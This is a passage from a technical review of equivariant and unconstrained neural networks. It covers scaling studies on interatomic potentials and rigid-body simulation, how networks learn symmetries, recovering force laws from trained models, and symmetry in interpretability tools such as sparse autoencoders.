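Mohsenvand applied the same idea to people's names, in questions such as "is Maria an ancestor of Tom?" A frozen language model with 7 billion parameters reads each statement separately. A small pair network then receives information about which mentions refer to the same person and who is whose parent, but not the names. It was trained on yes-or-no answers to questions about at most 16 statements. With 1,000 statements, it answered every test question correctly in all six runs, while the language model alone scored 44%.

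Each trained pair network is equivalent to a finite table, so a computer can check whether it is right at every size. When the correct answer to a question is no, the check merges all of Maria's descendants into one person and everyone else into another. The network can only add facts as it runs, and anything it derives about the original family it would also derive about the merged one. If it outputs no for the merged family, it must also output no for the original.

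A merger can't be undone, unlike a renaming, so it isn't a symmetry in the group-theory sense. But it can reduce a family of a thousand to a family of two, which lets the proof cover every size. A second check follows the chain of parents to cover cases where the answer is yes. Together, the checks proved that all 23 networks that had learned the task are correct at every size, provided that the language model reads the statements correctly and nobody is their own ancestor.

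Less regular text is harder to read. On family stories written by crowd workers, a similar combination answered 65% of the questions correctly. The language model alone answered 33% correctly, and the best frontier reasoning model tested answered 73%.

### Training on a single puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Swapping colours throughout a puzzle swaps them in its solution. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built this kind of symmetry into CompressARC, an equivariant network with 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, they trained it from scratch on that puzzle alone, without the solution, to find the puzzle's shortest description in bits. The network's answer is the grid it generates in place of the missing one.

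CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. That is a lot for a method that learns from one puzzle at a time, but large pretrained models now score far higher, even on later and harder versions of the benchmark.

CompressARC's score doesn't separate the effect of its symmetries from the effect of its search for a short description. A person also may not be able to read a description that is short in bits.

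## Equivariant and unconstrained networks compared at scale

A network trained on a single puzzle has little chance to learn a symmetry from examples, but one trained on millions of examples might learn it well. The drawbacks of building the symmetry in could then outweigh the benefits. Researchers have tested this mainly on physical systems in three dimensions, where rotational symmetry is exact. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms. The unconstrained networks in these tests lack built-in rotational symmetry, but they usually have other symmetries built in, such as invariance to renumbering the atoms.

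### Colliding objects

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid objects fall and collide. The network receives a scene of 3 to 10 objects at two moments and predicts the scene at the next moment. Each object is a mesh of triangles. Each triangle is a token, and an average scene has about 5,500 tokens. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the scene changes the correct prediction in the same way, provided that the direction of gravity is rotated or reflected too.

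One network is a standard transformer. The other, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, has a similar structure, but its layers are equivariant and it stores part of its internal state in blocks of 16 numbers that represent points, directions and rotations. Neither network has a positional encoding, so both ignore the order of the triangles. Both also move each object as a rigid whole.

The researchers measured training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. They tried budgets C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹, with several model sizes at each budget and practically unlimited data. The lowest achievable loss followed a power law for both networks:

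standard: 1.03 / C^0.268  
equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget. On the fitted curves, the standard transformer's loss is 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the exponents are too uncertain to show that the gap is closing. The standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss.

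This saving is in operations, which don't translate directly into training time. The equivariant network performs many small operations that use the hardware poorly, and two networks with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time. Without faster code, much of the saving could disappear in practice.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the equivariant network performed far better than the standard transformer. Data augmentation closed this gap when the transformer trained on transformed copies of the examples for thousands of epochs. In the arithmetic experiments of Sabbaghi and colleagues, by contrast, augmentation had left errors. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better. Augmentation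 therefore made up for missing data but did not help the transformer learn more from each operation.

The study covers only one task, and its largest compute budget is about a millionth of that used to train the largest language models of 2024.

### Forces on atoms

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing much slower quantum-mechanical calculations. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network for this task on 34 million molecular structures of about 27 atoms each. They trained each network on each structure once. The exponents below measure how quickly the loss falls as compute grows.

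| Network | Geometric information it uses | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, with no constraint | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | higher-order tensors, which capture finer detail of direction | 0.403 | 60% |

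The gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN grows by a factor of 1.8 with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiment with colliding objects, the gap stayed roughly constant. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured GPU-hours on identical hardware. The slopes again became steeper from the unconstrained network to the higher-order ones, so slower operations didn't cancel the advantage of equivariance. With enough parameters, the exponents for the amount of data rose in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.75.

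They also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry by adding its average error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the loss. This left the compute exponent unchanged and made each training step use about six times as much compute, which by itself puts the loss about 29% higher at a given compute budget. They tested only this penalty, which amounts to a form of data augmentation.

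In another test, the networks trained on 1% of the data for 100 epochs. Augmentation stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting and returned it to the curve it had followed with fresh data, but eSEN's lead kept growing. The effect of augmentation agrees with Brehmer and colleagues' result that it works like extra data.

The exponents probably reflect more than symmetry. All three constrained networks respect rotations by design, but they differ from one another far more than EGNN differs from the unconstrained network. GemNet-OC, which does better than EGNN, can relate four atoms in one message. Raising the order of eSEN's tensors from 2 to 4 also improved its exponent, although both versions are equivariant. Richer geometric features therefore seem to help a great deal. The sample-complexity theorems cannot explain the steeper slopes, since rotation removes only three of about 81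 coordinates in a typical molecule.

The unconstrained network was also a weak baseline. It got worse with more layers, while the equivariant networks improved up to about 12 to 16 layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because these became unstable when scaled up.

### Unconstrained models that keep up

A stronger unconstrained design has since matched eSEN. The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) treats each link between an atom and a neighbour as a token, and the links around an atom attend to one another. It learns to handle rotations from randomly rotated training examples. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled it up to 730 million parameters in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*.

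On a materials discovery benchmark, PET scored 0.924 at identifying stable materials and eSEN scored 0.925, where 1 is perfect. PET also had the lowest error on a test of heat conduction through crystal vibrations. These results used predictions averaged over a grid of rotations, but the averaging significantly affected only the predicted atomic positions. On SPICE, a dataset of drug-like and biological molecules, PET had a lower energy error than eSEN on all seven subsets and a lower force error on five. It also offered a very good trade-off between accuracy and speed.

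PET needed more passes through the data than eSEN. On SPICE it trained for three times as many epochs, but Bigi and colleagues estimate from running speeds that the two needed about the same compute.

Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, instead trained a standard transformer to represent rotations consistently. For a molecule m and a rotation g, their model TransIP has an additional loss

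‖f(g·m) − T(g, f(m))‖²,

where f(m) is the model's internal embedding of the molecule. T is a small network that learns to predict how the rotation changes this embedding. The penalty of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acted on the predicted energies and forces, whereas this one acts on the representation behind them.

After five epochs on a million molecules, TransIP's average force error was 255 meV/Å, compared with 600 for the same transformer with data augmentation. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, and an Å is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The augmented transformer may have been undertrained, because its larger versions did worse than its smallest one. After 80 epochs on four million molecules, TransIP did better than the small eSEN on energy but not on forces:

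| Model | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| TransIP, large | 1.60 | 14.7 |
| eSEN, small | 1.89 | 11.1 |
| eSEN, medium | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| GemNet-OC | 1.13 | 9.0 |

The large TransIP is faster than the small eSEN, processing about 25,000 atoms per second compared with about 15,000, but its forces are somewhat less accurate. The paper's claim of "comparable performance" therefore fits the comparison with the small eSEN better than those with the other two models.

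AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is the best-known system to drop built-in rotation symmetry. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in equivariant architectures and used data augmentation instead. Because this was one design decision in a much larger project, it is weaker evidence than a comparison that changes only the symmetry.

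### Why the comparisons disagree

The unconstrained networks in these studies differ greatly. The one Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used passes simple messages between pairs of atoms, while PET's attention can combine the directions of several neighbours within one layer. If much of eSEN's advantage comes from rich geometric features, PET may do well because it can form them without an equivariance constraint.

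The studies also differ in training length. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's main comparison used a single pass through the data, which favours a network that doesn't have to learn the symmetry first. Bigi and colleagues trained PET long enough to make up for its slower start. They measured the accuracy and speed of the finished model, whereas the scaling studies measured how accurate a model becomes with a given amount of training. A chemist who will run a model for months may care more about how fast it runs than about how much training it needed.

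The datasets also range from simulated collisions to crystals. A fairer test would add PET to Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's comparison, with the same data and the same number of GPU-hours. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that equivariance reduces the training needed on some tasks, but it does not show that the most accurate model must be equivariant.

### Which symmetries a network can learn

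Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of an example would cover each symmetry, assuming that predictions change noticeably when atoms move by about 0.1 Å:

- Mirror inversion needs two copies, including the original.
- Rotation needs about 20,000. This is the surface area of a sphere with a radius of 4 Å, divided into squares 0.1 Å wide.
- Shifts within a repeating box 10 Å wide need about a million.
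- Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms needs 30!, or about 3 × 10³².

A large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, so a network can learn rotational symmetry from the data. PET and nearly all its competitors build in symmetry under reordering of the atoms because a network can't learn that from the data.

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, trained PET on a harder target than forces, the parts of the electron density that vary very finely with direction. Physicists measure this variation by angular order, which is 0 for an energy and 1 for a force. At order 8, PET learned nothing in 2,000 epochs and ended up predicting zeros. Its symmetry error still fell, because a prediction of zero is perfectly equivariant. The same network learned the task when the researchers supplied the directions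 of neighbouring atoms in a form that included components up to order 4 or 8, but not when the components stopped at order 2.

Equivariant networks have their own difficulty with such quantities. The computation they need rises steeply with the angular order of their features, as the sixth power in the simplest implementation, so designers usually stop at a low order. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this limit by fitting MACE, an equivariant network, to electronic properties of slightly distorted gold crystals. When MACE could produce a component only by multiplying lower-order features together, it fitted that component on the training structure, but its predictions on new structures were often no better than predicting zero. A network with features of sufficient order did generalize.

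### Accurate but not symmetric

Domina and colleagues also measured how closely PET obeys rotation symmetry after training on a wide range of materials and molecules. They rotated each structure, rotated the prediction back, and calculated how much the result varied with the rotation. The median ratio of this symmetry error to the ordinary prediction error was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress.

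Such a model can still be accurate because, by Elesedy and Zaidi's equality, averaging its predictions over all rotations would remove only the squared symmetry error. If the symmetry error is 31% of the total error, its square is about 10% of the total squared error, and removing it would reduce the total error by only about 5%. Most of the error comes from getting the physics slightly wrong in the same way at every orientation.

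A test that looks only at symmetry gives a very different impression. In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) audited 64 pretrained models in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*. For the rotation test, they turned clusters of 13 atoms to eight random orientations and computed

score = exp(−(ΔE / 1 meV + ΔF / 1 meV/Å)),

where ΔE is the average change in energy and ΔF the average mismatch between the forces after rotation. Most models with built-in equivariance, including those of the MACE and GRACE families, scored above 0.98. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which have to learn the symmetry, all scored 0.000. Several others were in between.

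The exponential makes this score very strict. A model with a force error of 30 meV/Å and a symmetry error 31% as large would have a ΔF of roughly 9 meV/Å and score about 0.0001, even if its energy didn't change. A score near zero therefore means only that the symmetry error is at least several meV, and a model that has learned the symmetry approximately can score near zero, as can one that hasn't learned it. Many models also calculate with fewer digits, and rounding lowers their scores somewhat.

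Whether such errors matter depends on the use. Titanium atoms can form a body-centred cubic crystal that is unstable at low temperature. The forces in the perfect crystal cancel by symmetry, so an equivariant model that starts there never leaves it. PET's small asymmetries pushed the atoms towards a more stable arrangement. That may be useful, but it can also cause errors in software that needs to detect a crystal's symmetry. When Bigi and colleagues relaxed 256,963 crystal structures using the version of PET that derives its forces from its energy, 70% kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å, and 88% to within 0.1 Å. The version that predicts forces directly did much worse at the stricter threshold.

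Several methods can reduce the error. Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest training on more rotated copies, but PET already trains on randomly rotated structures. Abbott and colleagues found that larger versions of PET had smaller prediction and symmetry errors. They also found that the remaining asymmetry had little effect on most of the physical quantities they calculated, such as infrared spectra. Users can also average the predictions over many rotations. The Lausanne laboratory that develops PET produced all three of these favourable studies, so independent tests would be valuable.

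### Exact symmetry in practice

A model with a built-in symmetry may still violate a related one. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.99 on rotations in the audit but only 0.04 on mirror symmetry. Its architecture, like several others, enforces rotational symmetry but not mirror symmetry. Two EquiformerV2 models scored 0.05 and 0.02 on rotations, although their architecture is meant to be equivariant, so approximations in an implementation may break the intended equivariance.

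*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast the outputs of hundreds of pretrained image models change as an image begins to shift or rotate. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant, whatever their architecture. After training, vision transformers were often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, which have this symmetry built into their layers.

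The main reason is aliasing, in which coarse sampling turns fine detail into a false pattern. Suppose a row of pixels is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and a layer keeps every second pixel, starting with the first. The result is 0, 0, 0. If the row shifts by one pixel to 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1. Convolutions preserve shifts by whole pixels, but the steps that shrink the image do not. Activation functions cause a similar problem for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, because they create detail too fine for the pixel grid.

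An exactly symmetric model can still be wrong. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a MACE model on 572 calculations for molybdenum disulfide, updating all its weights. This version had the lowest force error of the three fine-tuned versions and kept its rotation symmetry to numerical precision. But when it was used to simulate a pure sulfur crystal, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. The original model and the other two versions completed all 10,000 steps.

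### Looking inside the layers

These studies mostly measure error, either in a network's predictions or in how those predictions change when the input is transformed. They don't identify the algorithm a network uses, and none tests whether equivariant networks are easier to understand.

Two studies do look at internal representations. Domina and colleagues split the activity in each part of PET according to how it responds to rotation. The input contains only distances, which stay the same when the molecule rotates, and directions, which rotate with it. The attention layers combine these into more complicated patterns, and a final linear step filters out those that don't suit the quantity being predicted. For roughly the first 20 epochs, all of PET's outputs behaved mainly like energies, which don't change under rotation. The force output then abruptly began to behave like a vector.

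Elhag and colleagues compared TransIP's embeddings of 100 molecules before and after a rotation. A single length-preserving matrix for that rotation accounted for most of the change in every molecule's embedding. The transformer had therefore learned something close to a shared rule for rotation without having one built in.

Both findings describe how internal features transform, which an equivariant architecture specifies in advance, and not what the features represent.

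## Reading physical laws and image features out of trained networks

Planetary motion is a useful test of what a network represents, because there are two well-understood ways to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler found that planets move along ellipses, which is enough to calculate where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains many other motions. A network that predicts orbits accurately might use either method or neither.

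### Five laws of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

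The researchers used an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. The probe fine-tunes the network on a small dataset, records its predictions on new inputs, and repeats this with many datasets, without examining the network's internals. In Newtonian mechanics, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities form a state that determines their later motion. A network that had learned this should make similar predictions for orbits with similar states, whatever the new task.

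Vafa and colleagues created 100 tasks whose answers were linear functions of the state. The fine-tuned networks gave similar answers for some very different states and different answers for some very similar ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five random samples of solar systems. The search returned a different formula for each sample, such as

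F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance r. When the researchers trained a model on the true states instead, the same search found Newton's law in every sample.

The five formulas are better evidence that the network lacks a single law than that it has five. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and when the predictions are poor, the best short formula may depend on which data happened to be sampled.

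The probe also gave poor results for the board game Othello. The networks trained on lists of moves usually predicted legal moves. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not enough to reconstruct it fully.

### Ellipses or forces

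*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins are neighbours. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the tokens' vectors with an R² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute the distance that Newton's law requires.

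More data or fewer bins would help. In a simpler task with points on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the shortfall followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

They instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, using simulated orbits around one fixed sun. This provides the map directly, but when the network predicts many steps ahead, it builds on its own earlier predictions, and small errors can grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust to such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every training set size. Without noise, tokens could do better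 when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues chose them.

Even with both changes, a network that could attend to 100 past positions didn't represent the force precisely. The third change was to shorten this window to two positions. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

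The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Since the sun is the same in every simulation, the acceleration depends only on the current position. A network with a long window can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

Linear probes suggest that the length of the window determines which description the network favours:

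| Quantity read by the probe | R² with a window of 2 | R² with a window of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the long window predicted orbits more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations. The probes don't show that the networks use these quantities. An R² of 0.9 is substantial, so each network contains much of the information needed for both descriptions.

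None of the three changes was designed to build in a symmetry. Continuous coordinates supply smoothness, noisy training improves stability, and the short window imposes locality in time. The network had to learn the problem's obvious spatial symmetry, rotation about the sun, from orbits with random orientations. As a side effect, the short window does make the network apply the same rule at all times, because its input of only two positions doesn't show how long the planet has been moving. But a window of 20 positions sliding along the orbit would have the same effect, so this symmetry doesn't explain the switch to forces.

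### Formulas for forces

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues had already extracted force laws from networks with more structure. They trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of four or eight particles that attract or repel each other. One function computes the messages between particles, and a second turns the sum of the messages arriving at a particle into its acceleration. This parallels Newtonian mechanics, in which a particle's acceleration is the total force from the other particles divided by its mass.

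The researchers trained four versions that differed in what the messages could contain. They compared the messages with the true forces and used symbolic regression to look for the force law in eight simulations.

| Version | Message | Fit to the true forces (R²) | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 numbers | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| Bottleneck | as many numbers as dimensions of space (2 or 3) | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
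| L₁ | 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | below 0.01 for electric charges, 0.98 to 1.00 otherwise | 6 of 8 |
| KL | 100 noisy numbers, with a penalty on the information they carry | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

All four versions have the same built-in symmetry under renumbering of the particles, and the first three predicted about equally well in most simulations. For springs in two dimensions, their errors were 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. The comparison is therefore close to a controlled test of interpretability. The differences in interpretability came from how compact the messages were, since the standard network had the same symmetry and was still unreadable.

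Cranmer and colleagues sketch a proof of why compact messages turn into forces. Leave out mass, and let φ be the function that turns the total message into the total force. If the network is right for a single neighbour with message e₁ and force f₁, then φ(e₁) = f₁. If it is also right for two neighbours, then

φ(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂ = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear. If a message has as many numbers as the force and φ can be inverted, the message must be a linear transformation of the force, such as a rotated or stretched copy. If a message has 100 numbers and the force has two, the message can vary in at least 98 dimensions without affecting the prediction, so its largest components may have nothing to do with the force.

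For springs in two dimensions, the search found a formula close to

message ≈ (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy give the displacement between the particles and r is their distance. This is one component of the correct force for a spring with a natural length of 1. It vanishes at r = 1 and changes sign there, because a stretched spring pulls and a compressed one pushes.

Symbolic regression found nothing meaningful when the researchers applied it directly to the data for all the particles. The graph network makes the search easier by splitting the problem into two functions that can be fitted separately. If the message function and the second function each have a billion candidate formulas, a joint search covers 10¹⁸ pairs, but separate searches cover only two billion formulas.

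The researchers also applied the method to a problem without a known answer, predicting the density around a halo (a clump of dark matter) from its own properties and those of its neighbours. On data from a simulated universe, the L₁ network used just one of its 100 message components. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one scientists had designed by hand.

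To test generalization, Cranmer and colleagues removed the 20% of halos with the densest surroundings from the training data and repeated the procedure. The network's error was 0.063 on the training halos and 0.142 on the removed ones. The formula extracted from the network fitted the training halos less well, with an error of 0.081, but generalized better, with an error of 0.089 on the removed halos.

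Building more physics into the architecture can make the law easier to recover. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and colleagues that built Newton's laws of motion into a graph network and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. This approach depends on knowing much of the mechanism in advance.

### Rotated copies in an image network

Image networks can learn symmetries that make them easier to describe. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. The architecture builds in symmetry under shifts through its convolutions, but not under rotation, scaling or changes of colour. Many of the network's neurons are still rotated, scaled or recoloured copies of one another.

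For example, the network has ten curve detectors that respond to the same kind of curve in different orientations. When researchers rotate an image that activates one of them, the others respond in turn. The network also has circle detectors for different sizes, usually in different layers, and detectors for the same pattern in different colours. Mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, are common in the middle layers.

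The weights follow the same pattern. Early curve detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation. If T rotates both detectors by the same angle, the weight from detector a to detector b is approximately unchanged:

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b)).

Rotational symmetry can shorten the description of a circuit. Ten detectors in one layer have 100 connections to ten detectors in the next, but if each connection depends only on the angle between its two detectors, ten descriptions cover them all. Olah and colleagues compare this to reading a program in which the same function has been copied into many places. A reader who recognizes the copies only has to understand the function once.

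The built-in symmetry under shifts saves even more work. Without it, the network might need tens of thousands of copies of each feature, one for each place in the image. Olah and colleagues consider this saving one of the main reasons anyone can hope to understand InceptionV1 systematically.

Learned families are less convenient because researchers have to find them by examining neurons, some members may be missing, and a copy can have small exceptions that a description of the whole family would leave out. The researchers selected some of their example circuits because the weights were clean.

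If the architecture enforced the rotations, the copies would be exact and researchers would know about them in advance. Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. It learned counterparts of many InceptionV1 features, including detectors for curves, boundaries and fur. However, they hadn't tuned the network and call its accuracy "abysmal", so the experiment doesn't show whether an accurate equivariant network would be easier to understand.

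To learn whether a built-in symmetry makes a network more interpretable, researchers would have to compare two equally accurate networks, one with the symmetry and one without. The proof-based test used on networks for S₅ could be one measure of interpretability. So far, few studies have compared matched models directly. Cranmer and colleagues matched their networks quite well, but all the networks had the same symmetry.

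### Building the symmetry into the tool

Researchers can also build symmetry into the tool they use to study a network, leaving the network itself unchanged. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) does this for sparse autoencoders, one of the most common interpretability tools.

A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so one neuron often takes part in several features. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features. Its encoder converts the network's activations into a long list of numbers, called latents, and sets all but a few to zero. Each latent has its own direction in the space of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results to reconstruct the original activations. Researchers train the autoencoder to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, hoping that each latent will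 correspond to one recognizable feature.

Rotations complicate this. When an image turns by 90 degrees, the activations usually change, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder may need separate latents for the same shape in each of four orientations. The training of Erdogan and Lucic pushes the encoder to produce the same latents for all four, and the decoder to reconstruct the activations for one standard orientation. A separately learned matrix M then accounts for the rotation:

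activations after p quarter turns ≈ Mᵖ · (z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …),

where zᵢ is the value of a latent and Dᵢ its direction. The same matrix has to work for every image, an idea that *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) had already used to measure equivariance.

A single matrix predicted activations after rotation well in several networks that had no rotation symmetry built in. In a small convolutional network, its predictions had an R² of 0.993, compared with 0.176 for the assumption that rotation changed nothing. The corresponding figures were 0.981 and 0.950 in a vision transformer, and 0.883 and 0.777 in a network for blood cells.

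Erdogan and Lucic first tested their autoencoders on artificial activations with known features. Each activation vector had 16 numbers and combined features from a set of 8 to 32. The equivariant autoencoders generally found directions closer to the true features and detected more reliably which features were active, especially when there were many features. But these autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately. The researchers suspect that ordinary autoencoders reduce their error by using directions that match no real feature but help to reconstruct many different inputs.

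Recovery was imperfect even though these artificial data were designed to fit the method's assumptions. In a variation with 32 features and randomly chosen standard orientations, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was 0.77 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match.

Because the true features of a real network aren't known, Erdogan and Lucic tested how well a classifier could answer questions about an image from an autoencoder's output. In one setting, the average F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for identifying a shape in a particular orientation rose from 0.56 with an ordinary autoencoder to 0.76 with an equivariant one. Part of the gain may come from extra information, because applying Mᵖ requires knowing how far the image was turned. When the question was only whether the shape was present, the score rose less, from 0.67 to 0.75.

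Tests on galaxies and blood cells avoid this problem, because the correct class doesn't depend on orientation and the classifiers used only the latents. The equivariant autoencoders again gave the best classification results, although they generally reconstructed the images less accurately. Ordinary autoencoders with four times as many latents still did worse at classification.

On two of the three networks for shapes, the equivariant autoencoders tended to have both better reconstruction and better features, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. The tests measure how useful the latents are to a classifier, not whether a person can understand them. Classifiers often did as well or better when they used the network's original activations instead of the latents.

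### Representations that depend on the viewpoint

Symmetry can also mislead anyone who interprets a representation without considering the symmetry group. In *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024) trained a network to compress small molecules into codes and reconstruct the molecules from them. Each code has one number per atom, and because the network is equivariant, renumbering the atoms reorders the numbers in the code.

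Distances between raw codes are a poor guide to how similar molecules are. Suppose a molecule with two atoms has the code (1, 5). Listing its atoms in the opposite order gives (5, 1), which is 5.7 units away, but a different molecule with the code (2, 4) is only 1.4 units from (1, 5). The point halfway between (1, 5) and (5, 1) is (3, 3), which may decode to a third molecule even though both ends represent the same one.

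A molecule with nine atoms can have up to 362,880 codes. When Hansen and colleagues plotted the raw codes for a dataset of about 130,000 molecules, they saw no structure. After they sorted the numbers within each code, molecules with similar properties appeared close together, and predicting a molecule's properties from its nearest neighbours became more accurate. Sorting, a form of canonization, removes the arbitrary order and keeps all other information in the code.

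No operation as simple as sorting works for rotations. For a network that classifies rotated digits, the researchers used random rotation-invariant combinations of its internal values. Groups of digits that were hardly visible in the raw representation then became clear.

Ordinary networks can have the same problem. A convolutional network trained with rotated images as data augmentation separated the digits clearly in a plot of upright images, but much less clearly in a plot of randomly rotated ones. An analyst who saw only the second plot might conclude that the network had learned little about digits.

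*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) extends this warning to interpretability research in general. It argues that a claim about a representation should specify which transformations leave the representation essentially the same, and that the conclusion should hold under all of them. For example, the length of a direction matters when researchers add it to a network's activations, but not when they remove everything along it. Results from these two interventions are therefore about slightly different objects, even if researchers describe both as the same feature.

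Equivariant networks may also have built-in features that they don't use. Lee et al. (2024), in *Deconstructing Equivariant Representations in Molecular Systems*, examined molecular networks that predict a single number and carry vectors and higher-order tensors in their layers. Training left many of these vectors and tensors unused, so an explanation based on the architecture alone would have included parts that contributed nothing. This wasn't necessarily apparent from the test results, but removing some of the unused types improved performance.
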